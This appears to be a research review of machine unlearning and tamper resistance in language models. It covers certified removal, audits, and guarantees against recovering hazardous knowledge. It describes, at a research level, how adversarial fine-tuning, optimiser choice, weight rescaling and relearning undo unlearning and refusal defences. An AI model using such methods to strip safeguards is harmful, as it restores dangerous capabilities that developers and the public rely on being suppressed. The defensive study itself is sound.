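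The algorithm could avoid this if the trained model had kept the information needed for later deletions. Radić and colleagues prove that this can require a lot of memorisation. For threshold learners of this kind, ordinary training on n points from a domain of size N keeps about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. To support the deletion of any m points, the model must keep on the order of m times as much. Preparing a model for this kind of unlearning may therefore mean storing more of the data that people might later want removed. These are worst-case results for unlearning that must work for every dataset and every request, so they do not show that a particular deletion from a particular language model is impossible.

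### Measuring the distance from retraining

Most unlearning methods for language models have no certificate, but an audit can show how far a method falls short of one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) divide a pool of data into batches and randomly choose half of them. They train a model on the chosen batches and the retained data, make it unlearn those batches, and then guess which batches in the pool it was trained on. They repeat this many times and may abstain when unsure about a batch.

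If the method were perfect, the guesses would be no better than chance. Any better performance gives a lower bound on ε, by the argument about the founding year. With a single batch that is present half the time and δ = 0, guessing correctly 95% of the time means that e^(−ε)/2 is at most 0.05, so ε is at least 2.3. Guessing many batches at once can give much larger bounds. In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, Sarmasarkar and colleagues found very small bounds for certified methods. For methods without a proof, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on retained data, the bounds were often above 50 or 60, where e^ε is so large that the definition offers no protection.

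An audit can refute a claim but not prove one, because a small lower bound may only mean that the guessing was poor. The main version also covers only δ = 0 and requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

Another option is to compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did this with language models of up to 1.7 billion weights. They taught each model two sets of invented facts, unlearned one set, and repeated the training without that set to produce the reference. Some unlearned models matched the reference well on the wordings used in training and unlearning. On paraphrases of the forgotten facts, however, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which makes the right answer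 roughly 17 times as probable.

The retrained reference model also varies between runs. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on individual held-out facts often changed noticeably, and one change in ten was larger than 0.93. An unlearned model that differs from a retrained model by less than this may be as close to it as another retrained model would be. Yang and Yeung had also set fixed limits on how much a model could change in other respects, and the retrained model met all their criteria in only one of 45 combinations of model and random seed.

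Tests that use too few facts can also miss failures. Yang and Yeung ranked a model's losses on forgotten facts against its losses on facts it had never seen. With four of each, there are 70 equally likely ways to arrange the ranks by chance, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Because they were testing up to 20 unlearned models together, they needed a p-value of 0.0025 to reject one. Their test therefore could not reject any model, however much it remembered, and it passed all 820. When they used 16 unseen facts instead of four, it rejected 498 of them.

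Even a large set of output tests can miss knowledge that has only been hidden. In 12 of the 45 combinations, a model passed every output test after Yang and Yeung simply subtracted a fixed amount from its scores for the answers it was meant to forget. Such tests can help to choose between methods not designed to cheat them, but they do not certify removal.

The training objective may itself steer a model away from the reference. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show this exactly for linear regression. Let c be the weight that gradient difference gives to the forget loss, so that c = 0 corresponds to retraining. For a single forgotten example, their formula gives

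error after gradient difference = (error of the retrained model) / (1 − ck)

where k measures how distinctive the example is, given the retained data, and ck must be below 1. If ck is 0.5, the unlearned model's error on the example is twice the retrained model's, and if ck is 0.9, it is ten times as large. The method goes past the reference whenever c is above zero, unless the retrained model happens to predict the example perfectly. Stopping when the forget loss matches the reference does not solve this. In experiments with classifiers of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues matched the forget loss and still found large differences in the models' outputs.

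### Knowledge that other documents support

A model retrained without the removed documents can still learn whatever the remaining documents support, which may include nearly all of the removed information. In Zhao and colleagues' linear model, removing an example from the training data multiplies the model's error on that example by 1 + k. If k is 0.01, the error increases by only 1%, because the remaining data already predict the example. Doikov and Koloskova prove a similar result for convex losses. If the retrained model predicts the removed data well, the minima with and without those data are close together. Unlearning is then easy to certify because the model barely has to change.

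In that situation, a certificate ensures that the knowledge stays. If the forget set is just one encyclopedia article about the World Health Organization, the reference model might still give the founding year correctly 99% of the time. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, the unlearned model can fail to give it at most 2.7% of the time. This is the right result for someone who asked a company to delete that article, but it is a failure for a developer who wanted the model to lose the fact, and a smaller ε would make that failure more certain.

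Koloskova and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular training examples, which is their aim, from removing a concept such as Harry Potter or a harmful subject. *SoK* describes certified work on removing a chosen feature from the data, but a subject like virology is not a single feature. To certify its removal, a developer would have to put every supporting document in the forget set, and the certificate would not reveal any they had missed.

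## What a guarantee against recovery would have to specify

The proof in certified unlearning covers only the documents a developer lists. Resistance tests can cover a whole subject, but they show only whether the model resisted the attacks the testers tried. Neither is enough to claim in general that the knowledge can't be recovered, and the two are hard to compare until developers say exactly what each covers.

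### The parts of a complete claim

A claim must specify whether its target is a set of documents, a list of facts or a capability, and each calls for a different reference model. For documents, the reference is a model retrained without them. For an unguessable fact, it is a model trained in a world where the fact was different. For a capability, it would be a model that lacks that ability but otherwise matches the released model. Developers can usually only approximate this last kind of reference.

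The claim also has to describe the attacker. In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues define an attack by the weights it trains, its optimiser, its rule for step sizes and its random sampling. A certificate for one such attack is "attack-relative". A robust certificate covers a whole family of attacks, so the guaranteed number of steps B must satisfy

B ≤ the shortest recovery time of any attack in the family

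The attacker's choice of optimiser alone can greatly change the result. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a defence that trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. The attack success rate against it was 4.0 when the attacker used Muon and 44.9 with RMSProp, another common optimiser. Attackers are not limited to fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case tests that also include pruning the network, merging it with other models, storing its weights with fewer digits and distilling it into a new one.

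*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) recommends starting with the learning rate and the number of training examples when specifying the attacker's budget. Rosati and colleagues count optimisation steps, and point out that a claim about compute would also have to include any compute the attacker uses before training. This can be almost none, since their rescaling of the *Deep Ignorance* models took one pass over some of the attention weights and needed no data. A claim that doesn't cover equivalent parameterisations therefore misses one of the attacks that need the least compute.

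A guarantee should specify in advance what performance counts as recovery and how much utility the model must keep, both at release and after the attack. Utility after the attack matters because an attacker who restores the knowledge but wrecks the model has gained little. The guarantee should also specify whether it is supported by a proof or a test, and whether a proof holds for every released model or only on average. If recovering the knowledge takes 1,000 steps for 90 models in 100 and one step for the other ten, the average is about 900 steps, even though a tenth of the models offer almost no protection.

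A complete claim might assume an attacker who has the released weights and 628 of the forgotten facts. The attacker may rescale the model in any way that preserves its outputs, then fine-tune all the weights with AdamW for up to 5,000 steps at any learning rate. The claim would be that the attacker cannot get the model to answer 35% of another 157 four-choice questions correctly without lowering its MMLU score by more than five points. The developer would then have to prove this or list the attacks that failed.

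The table shows what the main approaches specify. The entries for SAM come from the WMDP experiments of Fan and colleagues, filtering from *Deep Ignorance*, certified unlearning from Koloskova and colleagues, and curvature control from SpecDef. A blank means the approach does not specify that part of the guarantee.

| Part of the claim | SAM-based unlearning | Filtering | Certified unlearning | Curvature control |
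|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Hazardous biology, through a forget set | Text about biological threats | Any chosen training examples | Fine-tuning on any subject |
| Reference model | | The filtered model itself | A retrained model put through the same procedure | The untreated model, with the same outputs |
| What the attacker holds | In tests, 20 to 60 examples | In tests, 24,453 documents | Any data, but not the original weights | Any inputs of bounded length |
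| What the attacker may change | The weights | The weights | Anything | The weights, but not the number of layers |
| Budget | In training, a weight change of length 0.01; in tests, one to three passes | In tests, about 10,000 steps | Unlimited | In tests, five learning rates |
| Equivalent parameterisations | | | Covered | Not covered: extra layers undo the defence |
| Performance that counts as recovery | | | Any test | In tests, 60% on WMDP biology |
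| Utility kept | 42% on MMLU, against 44% without SAM | General knowledge about the same | | Same outputs, but harder to fine-tune for any purpose |
| Support | Test | Test | Proof | Proof for the curvature, tests for the resistance |

Certified unlearning has the strongest entries on the attacker, but its utility entry is blank, so a model with random weights could satisfy the definition. The other three approaches produce useful language models but specify much less about what an attacker could do to them.

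### Attempts to supply the missing parts

Some researchers have widened the range of data the attacker may hold. Nguyen and colleagues trained their curvature-based defence on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests and answers, and tested it on other examples from the same collection. They then repeated the attack with harmful examples from a different source making up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. With the defence, a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights had harmful scores between 2.5 and 3.0 after fine-tuning, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned the harmless tasks in the data slightly better. But the experiment simulates a service in which a company runs the training and customers supply only the data. Someone who downloads the weights can also choose the optimiser and the learning rate.

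For an open-weight model, the hardest part to supply is a lower bound on the attacker's time. Rosati and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, under conditions that keep the attacker's gradient from becoming small while the loss is still high. Let Δ₀ be the initial excess of the loss over its lowest reachable value, δ the excess at which the attacker succeeds, η the learning rate, and μ a constant that measures how strong the gradient stays. Then recovery takes at most about

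ln(Δ₀/δ) / −ln(1 − ημ)

steps. With Δ₀ = 1, δ = 0.01 and ημ = 0.1, 44 steps are enough. Like Tran and Woo's theorem, this is an upper bound, so it helps the attacker and not the defender.

Elementary calculus gives a bound of the kind the defender needs. Suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent and the gradient is never longer than G anywhere the attacker can go. One step then moves the weights by at most ηG, and the loss falls by at most G times that distance. To lower the loss by Δ, the attacker needs at least

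Δ / (ηG²)

steps, which is 1,000 when Δ = 1, η = 0.00001 and G = 10. An attacker who raises the learning rate tenfold reduces the guarantee to 100 steps. One who rescales the weights so that gradients can be ten times longer reduces it to ten. If high curvature L forces the attacker to keep η below 2/L, the guarantee becomes ΔL/(2G²), which fits Nguyen and colleagues' decision to train for high curvature and small gradients together.

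The difficulty is that G has to hold along every path the attacker might take. Rosati and colleagues make a similar point about the tangent kernel, a table that describes how small weight changes would alter the outputs. Its value at release does not limit an attack that changes the network's internal features. They conclude that a certificate would have to bound the attacker's progress throughout the allowed attacks, but leave open how to do this.

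They also cite a companion paper, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026), which they group with SpecDef as work on curvature changes that preserve the model's function, with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". Raising the curvature only for a chosen kind of text would in principle avoid SpecDef's interference with fine-tuning on other subjects. A finite-sample guarantee, in the usual statistical sense, holds for a stated number of examples, so a developer would not need unlimited hazardous text.

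A guarantee of this type can avoid the limit on certificates based on information, because rescaling a model changes its curvature but not its mutual information. However, the attacker can still rescale the model. If a defence preserves the function, the untreated model is one of the equivalent versions, and an attacker who can get back to it then needs only the untreated model's recovery time. The guarantee therefore has to show that getting back to the untreated model is hard or assume that the attacker does not try.

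A guarantee restricted to one kind of text also assumes that the attacker, who chooses the text, will use that kind. In the relearning tests, general background articles and even filler Latin restored forgotten knowledge, and a guarantee about biology papers would not automatically cover those texts.

Earlier defences seem to flatten the loss by aligning the slopes that matter for a particular task with directions that a layer hardly stretches. In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues propose defences that control this alignment deliberately. That might slow training on one task without affecting other tasks, but a certificate would still have to cover rescaling.

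### Entangled concepts

The target and the abilities that a developer wants to keep may also depend on the same internal features. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) derive a limit from this for diffusion models, which generate images from written prompts. They define the region of a concept, such as a horse, as the set of a layer's activations for prompts that produce it. The overlap is the share, from 0 to 1, of this slightly widened region that also belongs to other concepts.

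Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse. Let the sensitivity be the most that this probability can change for each unit of change in the activations. If a prompt always produced a horse before the edit, the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/sensitivity. Where the regions overlap, the same movement disturbs other concepts. The theorem states that

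average change in the other concepts' activations ≥ overlap × (1 − ε) / sensitivity

If any overlap exists, perfect erasure (ε = 0) forces this change above zero. Perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible.

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. STEREO, one of the most aggressive, almost eliminated the five target concepts. Indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack, brought them back only 3.5% of the time, but the score for drawing related concepts fell to 18 out of 100. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85 on related concepts, but indirect prompts recovered the targets 24.5% of the time. The damage was also greater where the estimated overlap was higher. After STEREO, the score for related concepts was 32 when the target was a castle (overlap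 0.27) and 2 when it was a dog (overlap 0.89).

The experiments are stronger evidence of a practical trade-off than the theorem, because the theorem measures how far activations move, not how much ability the model loses. A model retrained without horses would probably arrange its activations differently, so it would score badly on this measure even if it still drew donkeys perfectly. The measure is also an average over all the other concepts. If only seven concepts in a thousand overlapped with horses, an edit could ruin those seven and hardly change the average, so a bound based on overlap needs some assumption that links overlap to the average.

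For language models, the limit carries over least well to separate facts. A model retrained without 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors can still learn the other 180, however similar its activations for the two groups are. The requirement that erasure hold for every prompt is also much harder to meet for text, because a user can put the forgotten fact in the prompt, and any model that can use text in its prompt will be able to repeat it.

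The analogy is more convincing for capabilities. Virology and molecular biology share concepts and methods, and the filtered models in *DETER* did lose some biology knowledge along with medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al.) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive cybersecurity. Any claim that unlearning preserves utility in these areas should therefore include scores on the nearest useful skills, because an average over all of MMLU could hide the damage.

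### What different purposes require

Someone who asks a company to erase their personal data has a fairly well-defined target, and the natural reference is a model retrained without the records. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such a model may be enough if the complaint is that the company used the data without consent. The model might still infer things about the person from other people's data, but that may be acceptable if the company had consent to use those data. An attack budget is unnecessary here. The difficulties are finding all the records, including photographs in which the person appears only in the background, and removing them in time. California law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90.

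Other privacy complaints concern what the model reveals, and removal does not resolve them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records that still learns from the records of similar people. A user supplies the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about their health. Nothing in the weights came from that person's records, so even a perfect certificate of removal would not rule this out. In other cases, the law requires only suppression. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the search results it shows in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

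Copyright makes it difficult to define recovery. In US law, an output may infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and Bogen and colleagues note that no formula decides this. Removing the protected works does not prevent such outputs. CommonCanvas, an image model, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs that showed the character. Removing every cartoon mouse would also block lawful parodies and characters that infringe nothing. An output filter needs information about what Spiderman looks like in order to block him, so the complete system still contains that information even if the image model does not.

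Retraining does not settle a copyright dispute about causation either. If a company retrains without an artist's work and the model still produces similar pictures, copies or derivatives of the work could remain in the training data. Different pictures would not prove causation, because two models trained on the same data can give different outputs for the same prompt.

A claim about hazardous capabilities in an open-weight model needs every part in the table, because the attacker has the weights and chooses what to do with them. It also has to cover information the attacker puts in the prompt. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without the knowledge would be worse at finding and using the right papers than a model with it, just as human beginners are worse than experts, but they know of no direct test in large models. Such a test would help show how much a defender gains from removing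 the knowledge. A claim about the model's outputs would still not cover what people do with them, since harmless-looking answers can contribute to a harmful project.

### Measured resistance as one safeguard

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. By that standard, resistance measured in tests is useful against accidents and casual misuse, and a developer can combine it with other measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends combining pretraining, post-training and evaluation techniques for open-weight models with efforts to make society more resilient to their misuse. A developer can also give a small group access before publishing the weights and fix the weaknesses the group finds.

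The value of a guarantee against recovery depends on how much an attack costs. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Even several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Resistance to fine-tuning may therefore be a small part of the protection, and a developer cannot say how large a part without knowing what it would cost an attacker to overcome.

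Calling this resistance "removal" would wrongly imply that no new optimiser, or rescaling that takes little compute, could extract the knowledge from the weights. The difference matters most before release. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. A developer who believes hazardous knowledge is gone may publish weights that they would have kept private if the reported result had been "no recovery in 500 steps of AdamW at five learning rates".

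Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported having tested it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.
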